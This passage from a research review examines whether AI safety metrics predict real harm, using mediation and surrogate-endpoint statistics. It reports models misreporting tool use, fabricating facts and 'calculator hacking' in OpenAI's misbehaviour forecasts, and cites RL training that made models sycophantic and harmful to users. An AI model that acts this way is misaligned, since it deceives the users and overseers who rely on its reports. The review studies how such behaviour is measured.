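Srinivasan and colleagues assigned runs to arms at random, but the agents themselves determined whether anyone tested or fixed the program. The researchers acknowledge that only the arms' total effects are therefore causal, not the mediated shares.

Hidden common causes could bias the shares in either direction. If the manager stresses patient safety when handing out the work in some runs, the coders may write more cautious modules and fix problems more quickly, which would make fixing look more useful than it is. A poor first draft would have the opposite effect, because it gives the agents more harm to find and fix and may also leave the final program worse than average.

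The regression shows signs of the second problem. With the other variables held fixed, runs in which an agent discovered harm scored 0.176 lower. It is more likely that agents who write a good first draft have little harm to discover than that noticing missed sepsis cases causes more of them. The safety document may also improve the first draft. Draft quality would then be a common cause of discovery and score that the intervention changes, so recording it would not be enough to identify the natural effects.

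An attempted fix was associated with a sensitivity score 0.358 higher. Because the annotator could record a fix only after a discovery, this figure compares runs with and without an attempted fix only among those in which agents found harm. A hidden trait that raised the score by 0.5 would have to be 72 percentage points more common in the runs with a fix to explain the whole association, and 36 points more common to explain half. Fixing seems likely to have had some effect, but that effect could be much smaller than 0.358.

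This problem is easier to solve with agents than with people. The researchers could save each run when an agent discovers harm and make several copies. They could tell the agents in a random half of the copies to fix the harm, and the others to finish their own modules. All copies of a run would start from the same draft, so draft quality couldn't explain a difference in their final scores. A similar experiment could randomise testing by having the software run the complete program in half of the runs and show the agents the results.

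### One effect for every arm and model

The regression assumes that a fix adds the same amount to the safety score in every arm. This is doubtful, because a safety lead can rewrite any part of the program, while a coder in the ordinary team may only adjust one module. In the group chat, a message asking another agent to fix the problem also counts as an attempted fix.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lead raises the share of runs with an attempted fix by 40 percentage points, and that a fix adds 0.45 to sensitivity in the lead's arm but 0.25 in the ordinary team. Fixing then explains 0.18 of the lead's 0.264 gain (68 percent) using the first figure, or 0.10 (38 percent) using the second. The regression would give a share between these two, which would be wrong for both splits.

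The safety score's upper limit creates another interaction. Thirty-one percent of sepsis runs reached a perfect score, and a fix can't raise the score much in an arm where most programs already catch nearly every case. An analyst could address both problems by letting the effect of each mediator vary by arm, fitting a model that accounts for the upper limit, and reporting both splits. Srinivasan and colleagues' published analysis code should make this easier.

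### An annotator that knew the outcome

Before the annotating model read a run's transcripts, the researchers told it the program's final sensitivity, its average cost and the share of sepsis cases it missed, so that the model would know what harm looked like in that run. They also warned it not to reason backwards from the outcome, required a word-for-word quotation for every "yes", and told it to answer "no" when the evidence was ambiguous.

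Knowing the outcome could still affect the answers. If the final program did well, an ambiguous edit may look like a successful fix, which would make fixing look more protective and would probably inflate the mediated share. A passing remark about missed cases may look like a discovery of harm if the program did badly, which is another possible reason for the negative coefficient on discovery.

In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such information can change a judge's scores. AI agents made 1,255 attempts to write a test that detects a software bug, and the researchers checked separately whether each attempt had succeeded. An AI judge rated the agents' transcripts. Without knowing any results, it gave a successful attempt a higher score than an unsuccessful one 72.8 percent of the time. When the researchers told the judge whether the test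 had run and whether the test had failed on the faulty code, as it should, that figure rose to 83.1 percent. Showing the judge the correct repair for the bug made no clear difference.

The bias could be larger in the sepsis study than in that experiment, because the sepsis annotator was shown the outcome that the regression was meant to explain, whereas the experiment's judge was shown the result of a preliminary check. On the other hand, Yan and colleagues' judge gave ratings from 1 to 5, which impressions can influence more easily than yes-or-no answers backed by quotations.

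Quotations may not be a complete safeguard. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example in which two AI judges checked a database transfer and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One judge had also seen a false report from an "expert" that the transfer had failed, and it still marked the run as a failure.

An invented example gives a rough idea of how large the bias could be. Suppose 40 percent of the ordinary team's runs and 70 percent of the lead's runs end well, and half of the runs in each arm contain an ambiguous edit that has no effect. If the annotator calls the edit a fix in 90 percent of the good runs and 50 percent of the bad ones, the regression attributes 4 percent of the lead's gain to fixing. If the annotator calls it a fix in every good run and no bad one, the share rises to 29 percent, and it would reach 100 percent only if every run contained such an edit.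 The annotator's knowledge of the outcome is therefore unlikely to have produced the whole 76 percent unless ambiguous edits were very common.

The researchers could annotate the transcripts again with the outcome hidden. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) describes a more informative test for AI judges of written summaries, in which the judge sees the same text with no label, a true label or a false one. Applied here, the annotator would read each transcript with no outcome, with the true outcome and with a false one. If it records more fixes when a false outcome makes a bad run look good, the published annotations are suspect. Tapwal and colleagues also reduced the influence of labels by making the judge choose and lock its evidence before scoring. Measuring whether agents tested their work may not require an annotator, because the software can log whether an agent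 ran the complete program.

If nobody can repeat the annotation, an analyst can at least vary the assumed error rates. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies, describes an analysis that did this for deaths among patients taking antipsychotics. The assumed share of medical events captured in the records ranged from 25 to 75 percent, with separate values for patients who lived and patients who died. Some events explained more of the difference in mortality when the assumed share was lower.

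### The contrast between the lead and the document

The safety document provides the best support for Srinivasan and colleagues' reading. It raised sensitivity by 0.152 without increasing testing or discovery, and almost none of that gain passed through the mediators. The researchers conclude that the document made the agents more cautious when they wrote their modules, whereas the lead made someone check the whole program.

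This contrast is evidence against the annotation problem. If the annotator had recorded more fixes whenever a run ended well, the document's arm should have shown more fixes too. At the lead's rate, the mediators would have accounted for about 0.115 of the document's gain, well above the top of its interval. But the lead's transcripts may contain more ambiguous edits, because the lead has permission to change everything.

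The contrast is much weaker evidence against hidden common causes. If cautious managers made fixing look twice as useful as it is, the lead's share would be too high, but the document's would stay near zero because the document doesn't cause agents to make more fixes.

The result for the arm with both measures is consistent with two separate routes. Its indirect effect, 0.198, is almost the same as the lead's, and the remaining 0.120 is close to the document's effect outside the mediators. The ordinary team, the lead, the document and the combination also form a two-by-two experiment that doesn't depend on the annotations. The lead adds 0.264 without the document and 0.166 with it, while the document adds 0.152 without the lead and only 0.054 with it. An operator choosing one measure for this task therefore has good reason to start with the lead, whatever the true mediated share is.

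### A simulated outcome

No patient's treatment depended on any of these programs. Every run also used the same 100 test records, so a thousand runs show precisely how the programs handle 28 particular sepsis cases but provide little evidence about other patients. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

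In the sepsis study, the agents' behaviour is the mediator and the safety score is the outcome. A developer who wants to know whether a better score led to less harm needs an analysis with the score as the mediator. Even a perfect version of the study would explain why the score rose, but would not show whether the rise would protect anyone.

### Analyses of live deployment

Searches of preprints and the web up to early December 2026 found no published mediation analysis that links a developer's safety metric to harm in live deployment. One reason is the lack of a common unit, described earlier. Companies have also only recently begun to publish comparisons of test scores with live results, as Schultzberg notes.

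Researchers have used mediation analysis on AI systems for other purposes. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes almost all of an AI tutor's effect on exam scores to the time and effort students put in, and tests how sensitive this result is to hidden common causes. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) studies AI agents that bid in auctions. One way of explaining the rules changed their bids, but the estimated share of that change mediated by the agents' stated understanding was close to zero, and at most 35 percent. This is a reason for caution about any analysis that takes its mediators from what agents write.

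OpenAI published a test score and a live measure for the mental-health update described earlier. Both are based on the model's replies rather than on what happened to users. OpenAI also cautions that the test's error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts from replayed conversations with live results for 20 kinds of misbehaviour across three releases of OpenAI's models, and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. The live outcome was again a model's grade of each reply, not harm to a user.

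The Brazilian bank Nubank came closer to the design needed, although it wasn't studying harm. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, tested versions of its customer-service agent on simulated customers before running live randomised trials. In one trial, the agent developed this way raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a human by 4.9 percentage points, and raised a satisfaction score by 36.69 points. To test a safety metric with such a trial, a bank would also need to grade the live conversations and find out which of the same customers later lost money.

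## Whether changes in the metric predict changes in harm across many interventions

Suppose the bank knows that better advice accounted for half of the fall in losses. It must now decide whether to release another update, which raises the pass rate by five points. The mediation analysis explains the last update, but the new one may raise the pass rate by adding a stock sentence, or improve advice only for customers who were never at risk. Before release, the bank knows only how the score changed, so it needs to know how often a gain of that size has come with a fall in losses in similar updates.

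Medical researchers face the same decision when a trial lets them measure tumour size within months but survival only after years. They have proposed several criteria for a good surrogate, but only some help with the next decision.

### Prentice's criterion and the proportion explained

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A measure counts as a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects the measure is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The main requirement is that, among people with the same value of the surrogate, the outcome doesn't depend on the treatment. The bank's rubric fails this requirement because, at both grades, losses were lower on the new version than on the old one.

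Few measures meet this standard exactly, so researchers also report how close a measure comes. They can do this by calculating the proportion of treatment effect explained, using the coefficient-shrinking method described earlier. For the bank, the proportion was 63 percent.

Hidden common causes can mislead both measures. In Chen's counterexample, the score fails Prentice's criterion even though the update lowers harm entirely through it.

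If a measure meets the criterion, it can be used for prediction. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several short-term measures into one forecast of a long-term outcome. They tested the method on a job-training programme in California. From three sites, they learned how employment and earnings in the first six quarters related to later employment. They then predicted the programme's effect over nine years at a fourth site, Riverside, and came close to the measured effect. Similarly, a developer could learn from old logs how scores relate to harm, use that relation to predict harm for each conversation in a new trial, and compare the predictions between arms.

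The method also requires comparability: a given score must imply the same risk of harm in the new trial as in the old logs. The bank's stock sentence would violate this, because it changes the risk that a pass implies. And if no dataset contains both the intervention and the harm, researchers can't test Prentice's condition. Athey and colleagues therefore recommend building a library of surrogates that have predicted long-term effects in several studies.

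### Principal stratification

Another approach, which Frangakis and Rubin introduced in 2002, sorts people by the value the surrogate would take under each treatment. The bank's customers fall into four groups: those whose conversations would pass on both versions, on neither, only on the new one, or only on the old one. A customer's group doesn't depend on which version they get, so comparing the arms within a group keeps the benefit of randomisation.

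*Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials* (Jiang, Ding and Geng, 2015) uses these groups to define two requirements. Causal necessity means the treatment has no average effect on the outcome in groups where the surrogate stays the same. Causal sufficiency means it has some effect in groups where the surrogate changes. The fraud-line button would violate causal necessity if it protected customers whose advice was already good.

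The bank can't check this directly, because it sees each customer's grade on only one version. If the update never turns a pass into a fail, 70 percent of customers would pass on both versions and 20 percent only on the new one. The customers who would always pass have 10 losses per 10,000 on the old version. On the new version, they and the customers whose grades improved together have 8 per 10,000, so the rate among those who would always pass could be anywhere from 0 to 10.3.

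A second trial can settle the matter. In a hypothetical second market, 50 percent of customers would always pass, 40 percent would improve, and passing conversations on the new version lead to 9 losses per 10,000. If each group has the same loss rate in both markets, the only rates that fit both trials are 7 per 10,000 among customers who would always pass and 11.5 among those who improved. The update therefore prevents 3 losses per 10,000 among customers whose grades it didn't change, so causal necessity fails.

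Jiang and colleagues show that at least three trials are needed if the treatment can also worsen the surrogate for some people. They analysed ten trials of colon cancer treatment, using survival without cancer at three years as a surrogate for survival at five. They found that treatment probably worsened the surrogate for some patients, but still concluded that the surrogate met both requirements. That conclusion depends on the groups responding alike in every trial.

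### The surrogate paradox

Neither requirement ensures that the outcome moves in the right direction. The surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, can occur even if improving the surrogate would itself help on average. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with invented figures for a heart drug that affects survival only by suppressing extra heartbeats.

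| | Patients who depend on suppression (30%) | Patients who barely need it (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Beats suppressed without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Beats suppressed with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survival if beats continue | 0% | 98% |
| Survival if beats are suppressed | 98% | 99% |

The drug raises the share of patients with suppressed beats by 62 percentage points. Suppressing the beats in everyone, rather than in no one, would raise survival by 30 points. But the drug lowers survival by 4.9 points, because it increases suppression most in patients who barely benefit from it and reduces suppression in patients who depend on it. Safety training could similarly improve a chatbot's safety score and increase harm if it made the chatbot much better in easy conversations and slightly worse in dangerous ones.

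*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that VanderWeele proposed for judging the risk of the paradox:

- Could the treatment harm people by a route that bypasses the surrogate?
- Could the association between the surrogate and the outcome come from a common cause?
- Could the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

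If the answer to all three is "probably not", the surrogate is safer to use, but this is a judgement and not a test.

Yin and colleagues derive a testable condition for ruling out the paradox when the surrogate and the outcome each have two values, assuming that the whole effect passes through the surrogate. Let *a* be the share of untreated people with both a good surrogate value and a good outcome, *b* the share of untreated people with neither, and *c* the share of treated people with a bad surrogate value. The paradox is impossible if improving the surrogate raises the share of good outcomes by more than the smaller of 2*a* + *b* and *a* + *c*. Below that threshold, the paradox occurs in some population consistent with the same data. In the heart-drug example, the threshold is 37 points and the effect of suppression is 30 points, so the data don't rule out the paradox.

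This condition is of little use when harm is rare. If the bank released only its training, *a* would be about 70 percent and *c* 10 percent, so good advice would have to save 80 customers in every 100, but it saves only 0.3. A metric that most conversations already pass can't meet the condition when only a few customers in 10,000 lose money.

Statisticians are still working on safer ways to use surrogates. The method in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight on a surrogate towards zero if the data are compatible with the surrogate indicating the wrong direction of effect.

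### Trial-level surrogacy

The criterion closest to the developer's question treats each trial as one data point. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work by Buyse and others in 2000, which separated two properties. A surrogate is individual-level if it is associated with the outcome among the people in a trial, and trial-level if the treatment's average effect on it predicts the treatment's average effect on the outcome across trials. The usual measure of the trial-level property is the squared correlation between these two effects, which is 1 if a linear model predicts one perfectly from the other and 0 if the other doesn't improve the prediction at all.

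Comparing effects across interventions has two advantages over mediation analysis for AI developers. The score and the harm don't have to be measured on the same unit, so a developer can pair a benchmark gain with the fall in harm from a randomised release. Random assignment also keeps hidden common causes of the score and the harm from biasing the estimated effect on either one.

Testing whether changes in the metric predict changes in harm takes many interventions. If a developer had ten past updates, measured without error, and found a squared correlation of 0.6, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.89. Hughes and colleagues also warn that a confidence interval for the average relation can be narrow even when trials differ widely, so they recommend prediction intervals, which show the likely range in a new trial. Even a strong past relation may not hold for the next intervention,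 which may harm people in a way that none of the earlier ones did.

### Mediation without prediction, and prediction without mediation

Schultzberg constructed two counterexamples, one for each direction, to prove that neither mediation nor prediction implies the other. Both are easy to restate in terms of harm.

In one case, the score carries the entire effect of every update and no common cause interferes. Four equally likely updates could look like this:

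| Change in score | Change in harm per point of score | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| +2 | +0.5 | +1 |

Within each update, conversations with the same score have the same expected harm in both arms, so Prentice's criterion holds. A perfect mediation analysis of any one of these updates would show that 100 percent of its effect on harm went through the score. But harm rises after half of the one-point gains and half of the two-point gains, so the size of the gain doesn't predict whether the next update will raise harm.

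In the opposite case, an underlying behaviour affects both the score and harm. If an update improves this behaviour by 3 points, the score rises by 3 and harm falls by 3, and the two changes match in the same way for every other update. Each conversation's score also includes random error unrelated to harm, so two conversations with the same score, one from before the update and one from after, still differ in expected harm by 3. Adjusting for the score therefore explains none of the update's effect on harm, even though the change in the score predicts the change in harm exactly.

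Prediction requires judging whether the next update resembles the earlier ones, and mediation evidence can still help with that. If the bank knows that its earlier score gains came from useful advice, and a sample of new replies shows that the latest gain came from a stock sentence, it has good reason not to apply the old relation between scores and harm.

### Correcting for noise in the record

Even with a long record of past updates, a developer has only estimates of their effects. Noise in those estimates makes the relation between effects on the metric and effects on the outcome look weaker than it is. Schultzberg illustrates this with an invented customer-support agent. The metric is the share of test replies that resolve a request correctly, and the outcome is the share of real requests resolved without a human or a repeat contact within seven days. All effects are in percentage points.

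| | Variance of effects on the score | Variance of effects on the outcome | Covariance | Squared correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 5 | 0.18 | 0.465 | 0.24 |
| After removing noise | 4 | 0.09 | 0.465 | 0.60 |

The squared correlation is the covariance squared, divided by the product of the variances. Noise adds 1 to the variance of the score effects and 0.09 to that of the outcome effects, but does not change the covariance if the two sets of errors are unrelated. A true squared correlation of 0.6 then appears as 0.24. To correct for this, the developer subtracts the error variances, which it can calculate from the standard error of each estimate, from the observed variances. In simulations with 200 past interventions, a true value of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the correction removed most of the bias, but the typical error was still about 0.17.

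Mediation analysis needs the score and the harm from the same conversations, but then chance affects both estimates together, which violates the condition about unrelated errors and inflates the covariance. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors turned a true 0.60 into 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 turned it into 0.98. A developer could avoid this by randomly splitting each trial's users in half, then estimating the effect on the score from one half and the effect on harm from the other.

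If a record contains only changes that passed an earlier check, the relation between the metric and harm can also look stronger than it is, although we might expect the narrower range of scores to make it look weaker. This can happen because subtracting the noise can remove more variation than the record contains. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a relation with a true strength of 0.6 was estimated as 1, a perfect relation.

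### A rule for releasing, testing or rejecting

Schultzberg uses the corrected figures to derive a rule for handling a new change. If the true effects and the errors follow normal distributions, the developer can predict the outcome from the score gain, with a margin of uncertainty. The developer releases the change if the probability that it improves the outcome is at least 90 percent, rejects it if that probability is at most 10 percent, and otherwise runs a randomised trial.

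For the support agent, the average change raises the score by 0.5 points and the outcome by 0.05. Each additional point on the score raises the predicted outcome by 0.093. For a gain of 2.94 points, the predicted improvement is about 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the chance of no improvement is 10 percent. For a one-point gain, it is about one in three. The developer therefore releases changes that gain at least 2.94 points and rejects those that lose at least 3.02.

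This rule settles only about a fifth of cases, with 14 percent of changes released and 6 percent rejected. The threshold for release would be 4.84 points if the true squared correlation were 0.3, and 1.85 points if it were 0.9. For a safety metric, the rule would limit how often a released update fails to reduce harm, but not how much damage such an update does.

All of this assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the earlier ones. Pooling different kinds of change can create a correlation that exists within none of them. Suppose prompt edits barely move the score or the outcome, while new models improve both by a lot. Across all changes, higher scores go with better outcomes, even if the score doesn't predict which prompt edit or which model is better. In Schultzberg's worked example, two classes each have a squared correlation of zero, but pooling them gives 0.81.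 A developer should therefore analyze filters, prompt edits and new models separately and define these classes before looking at the results, although this leaves fewer data points in each.

### The test on Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of randomised headline tests. After exclusions, the analysis covered 183 headline changes. An AI judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of people who clicked.

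The corrected squared correlation was 0.023. Noise can't explain this low value, because it would have reduced the observed figure by only about a third. The rule required a gain of 134 points for release, on a scale that allows at most 100, so no change qualified and all went to a trial.

The metric was deliberately a poor match for clicks, because a headline that withholds the point may attract more clicks than a clear one. The test therefore shows how the rule behaves when a precisely measured score is nearly useless for prediction. Because the outcome was clicks rather than harm, the test provides no evidence about whether any safety score predicts harm.

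### OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour

In the closest published test for safety metrics, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used the replayed conversations described earlier to forecast how often new models would misbehave in live use. They tracked 20 categories, including hateful content, help with violent crime, invented facts and false claims about tool use.

The comparison for the replays was an evaluation that OpenAI already publishes, made up of challenging prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Nine categories of disallowed content over three successive releases gave 27 cases, and in 13 of them the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13 (92 percent) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54 percent), about what guessing would give. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremist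 content, where they drew no unsafe replies from either model and so indicated no change. Across all 27 cases, the replays gave the correct direction in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

The correlation of 0.91 mentioned earlier, across 60 pairs of category and release, doesn't show whether the replays predicted rates better than assuming that each rate would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed substantially, but in only 3 of the other 9.

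| Misbehaviour per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, and assuming no change would have been closer. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live one, which engineers may be able to fix. They froze the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the live results, but after the model's release and an improvement to the replay system.

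None of this establishes trial-level surrogacy for harm, partly because the live outcome was an AI grader's judgment of replies rather than a measure of harm. A reply that helps with a violent crime counts the same whether the user was writing a novel or went on to hurt someone. The same grader also judged the replayed replies, so a mistake it made in both sets would look like a successful forecast.

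The live changes also did not come from randomised releases. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within a release than between consecutive releases. Three model changes are too few to estimate a relation within any one category, and pooling the categories raises the problem of mixed classes.

Outsiders can attempt similar forecasts with public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used five OpenAI models to replay about 100,000 WildChat conversations, which users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. For each category of misalignment, they ranked the models by its rate on WildChat and again by its rate in live use. The average rank correlation was 0.57. The forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, as for the others.

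### Safety benchmarks and later misalignment

A developer may also want to know whether a model's safety score today predicts how it will behave after further training. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tested this with 11 small open models and seven safety benchmarks. The researchers trained the models by reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that score well, in three settings: a therapy chatbot, a general advice chatbot and political questions. Simulated users supplied the rewards, and half preferred replies that were bad for them, such as encouragement to start smoking. The researchers then measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the other users.

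Most of the benchmarks failed to predict how harmful models became after training, but a sycophancy test was the main exception. Models that were less sycophantic before training became less harmful in the advice setting, with a rank correlation of −0.87. The correlation was weaker for political questions (−0.57) and statistically indistinguishable from zero in the therapy setting (+0.31). A discrimination test was associated with less harm in the therapy setting and more harm on political questions. Larger models also became less harmful as therapists but more harmful as general advisers.

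Tests on models of this size with simulated users can't show how leading systems will behave, and the study compares different models rather than successive updates to one model. Still, the changes of sign are a reason not to assume that a relation found in one product holds in another. The sycophancy test predicted harm best where the harmful strategy was to work out what a user wanted to hear, which is close to what the test measures.

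### Why launch decisions hide drift, and how audits reveal it

Suppose a developer finds a metric that predicts harm and starts releasing updates with large score gains without a trial. The developer then measures harm only for updates with middling scores. If large gains stop reducing harm, perhaps because the developer has begun to train on the metric, the remaining trials may look the same as before. Schultzberg proves that the data from those trials are compatible with any failure rate, from 0% to 100%, among the updates released without a trial.

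In one simulation, each period brings 150 candidate changes, and the release rule is meant to ensure that at most 10 percent of released changes fail to help. Partway through, the relation between score and outcome breaks, so that true score gains beyond 2 points make the outcome worse. The developer keeps releasing about 19 changes per period, but 31 percent of them now fail to help. A statistical alarm based on the remaining trials detects the break in only 1.7 percent of runs.

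The developer can remedy this by running trials on a random sample of the changes that the rule would release anyway. When 40 percent of releases were audited, the same kind of alarm detected the break in 96 percent of runs, typically after three or four periods. The trials don't have to delay a release, because a small share of users can stay on the old version while everyone else gets the new one. The sample must be random because auditing only the updates that worry the engineers would mislead them about the rest.

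For safety updates, an audit leaves some users without a protection that probably works, so the limits on withholding discussed earlier apply. Auditing rejected updates is harder to justify because it would expose users to a change that the developer expects to harm them. Few developers will have close to 150 candidates per period. A developer that releases only a handful of safety updates a year has too few to sample from and should measure harm after every release.

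## Why an average split can miss rare and severe harm

A developer that measures harm after every release still has to decide how to weigh mild incidents against severe ones. Developers usually give each incident a severity score, average the scores over all conversations and split the change in that average. An update that prevents many small harms can then look like a success even if it also causes a few disasters.

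### An update that lowers average harm

In another invented example, a bank trains its chatbot to give better payment advice. More conversations pass the rubric, and fewer customers lose small sums. But the new version hands fewer conversations to human staff, who used to spot the rare, elaborate scams that cost people their life savings. The bank gives a small loss a severity of 1 and the loss of life savings a severity of 100.

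| Per million conversations | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Mild incidents (severity 1) | 1,000 | 400 |
| Severe incidents (severity 100) | 1 | 3 |
| Harm (incidents × severity) | 1,100 | 700 |

Harm falls by 400 units, from 1,100 to 700. Suppose better advice accounts for the whole fall in mild incidents and has no effect on severe ones. The new version with the old grades would produce 1,000 mild and 3 severe incidents, or 1,300 units of harm. The natural indirect effect is 700 − 1,300 = −600, and the natural direct effect is 1,300 − 1,100 = +200. Changing the grades first gives the same figures, because the two routes don't interact.

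The proportion mediated is 150 percent, so the bank could truthfully announce that better advice accounts for more than all of the improvement, even though three times as many customers lose their life savings.

A careful reader can tell from a share above 100 percent that the direct effect is harmful, but the share depends on the severity weights, even when the customers' losses are identical. If the bank counted every incident equally, the total would fall from 1,001 to 403 and the share would be 100.3 percent, which looks like near-perfect mediation. If it gave lost life savings a weight of 300, the total effect would be zero. With a weight of 1,000, harm would rise from 2,000 to 3,400 and the share would be −43 percent.

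### How many conversations it takes to see the disasters

By the standard formula for comparing two small rates, *p*₀ and *p*₁, a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if each arm contains

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₀ + *p*₁) ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

conversations. For a rise from 1 to 3 per million, this gives 7.8 million. A test that looks only for a rise, and not for a fall, needs 6.2 million. The bank therefore needs about 7 million conversations in each arm to detect that severe incidents have tripled. Detecting the fall in mild incidents takes only about 30,000.

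If the bank plans its trial around the mild incidents, there is a nearly 90% chance that neither arm will have a severe one. The bank would then estimate that harm fell from 1,000 to 400, entirely through better advice. A million conversations in each arm would not help much. The new version would still have no more severe incidents than the old one in more than one in five such trials. The estimated direct effect of +200 would have a margin of error of about 390, because it depends on roughly four incidents.

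### Direct and indirect effects at a given percentile

One alternative to the average is to split the change in a percentile of harm. The 95th percentile, for example, is the level of harm that 95 percent of conversations do not exceed. Hsu, Huber and Yen (2023), in *Doubly Robust Estimation of Direct and Indirect Quantile Treatment Effects*, define the effects as follows, where *Q* is the chosen percentile across all conversations:

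Natural direct quantile effect = *Q*[*Y*(1, *M*(0))] − *Q*[*Y*(0, *M*(0))]

Natural indirect quantile effect = *Q*[*Y*(1, *M*(1))] − *Q*[*Y*(1, *M*(0))]

At any one percentile, the two effects sum to the total change because the middle term cancels, as it does with averages. Changing the metric first can again give a different split. Averaging the effects over every percentile from 0 to 100 gives the ordinary natural effects.

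To estimate them, the analyst picks a level of harm *a* and records whether each conversation's harm was at most *a*. Applied to this outcome, the mediation formula gives the share of conversations that would stay at or below *a* on the new version with the old grades. The analyst repeats this for many levels to build the whole distribution, then reads off the percentile. Hsu and colleagues add a correction that protects the estimate against errors in some of the statistical models, and they fit those models on one part of the data and apply them to another. The causal assumptions are as demanding as before. In a study of a job-training programme, Hsu and colleagues found that training raised earnings directly across a wide range of percentiles, while the indirect effects through better health were mostly close to zero.

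At the bank, the results depend on which percentile the analyst chooses.

| Percentile of harm | Old version | New version, old grades | New version | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th, 95th or 99th | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 99.95th | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 99.9998th | 1 | 100 | 100 | +99 | 0 |

About 99.9 percent of conversations cause no harm on either version, so every percentile analysts normally report is zero before and after the update. The rise in severe incidents appears only around the 99.9998th percentile, and the bank would need millions of conversations to estimate that percentile.

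Dropping the harmless conversations doesn't solve this. The severe share of incidents rises from 0.10 to 0.74 percent, but it would have risen to 0.25 percent even if severe incidents had stayed at one per million, because there were fewer mild ones. The update changes which conversations lead to an incident, so a comparison of only those conversations is no longer randomised.

Quantile methods work better for outcomes that vary across most of the population. *Quantile Mediation Analytics* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) develops a method for continuous measures such as children's body mass index, for which the 95th percentile is the clinical threshold for obesity. The model gives simple formulas, but in it a direct effect must be zero at every percentile or at none. The bank's update doesn't fit that model because it directly affects only the most severe outcomes.

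Splitting the indirect effect by percentiles of the metric could show the bank whether its benefit came from improving the worst-graded conversations, but not whether it prevented the worst losses. Geraci and Mattei (2017) use a similar split in *A Novel Quantile-Based Decomposition of the Indirect Effect in Mediation Analysis*. They study how smoking in pregnancy affects infant mortality through birthweight, and split the indirect effect according to where babies rank by weight. Srinivasan and colleagues compared 10th-percentile safety scores between agent teams but didn't split the effect.

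### Thresholds and worst fractions

A more practical measure for rare harm is the exceedance probability, the probability that harm is more severe than a stated threshold. The same formula gives it, without the last step of converting probabilities into percentiles. With a threshold of 10, the bank's exceedance probability rises from 1 to 3 per million. The direct effect is +2 per million and the indirect effect is zero, so none of the rise went through the metric.

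The threshold can be easy to interpret, such as a loss that the customer can't recover from within a year. The bank should choose it before seeing the data, since it could otherwise pick a threshold that shows a large improvement, such as zero. An exceedance probability also doesn't measure how far harm exceeds the threshold, so it would stay the same if that harm went from lost savings to lost lives.

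Another option is to measure the average harm in the worst fraction of cases. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses the worst tenth, a common choice in research on language models. That fraction is much too large for rare harm. The worst tenth of a million conversations contains every incident on both versions, so its average is ten times the overall average and falls by the same 36 percent. But in the worst 10 conversations per million, average severity rises from 10.9 to 30.7, entirely through the direct route. The measure worsens for any fraction below about 600 per million and improves for any fraction above it.

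The average of the worst cases also has to be finite. A tail-shape parameter, *ξ*, describes how quickly extreme values become rarer. A negative value means severity has an upper limit, zero means extremes become exponentially rarer, and a positive value means the tail is heavy, so extremes remain fairly common. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that *ξ* below 1 guarantees a finite tail average. If *ξ* is 1 or more, both the tail average and the overall average are infinite, so splitting the overall average has no meaning.

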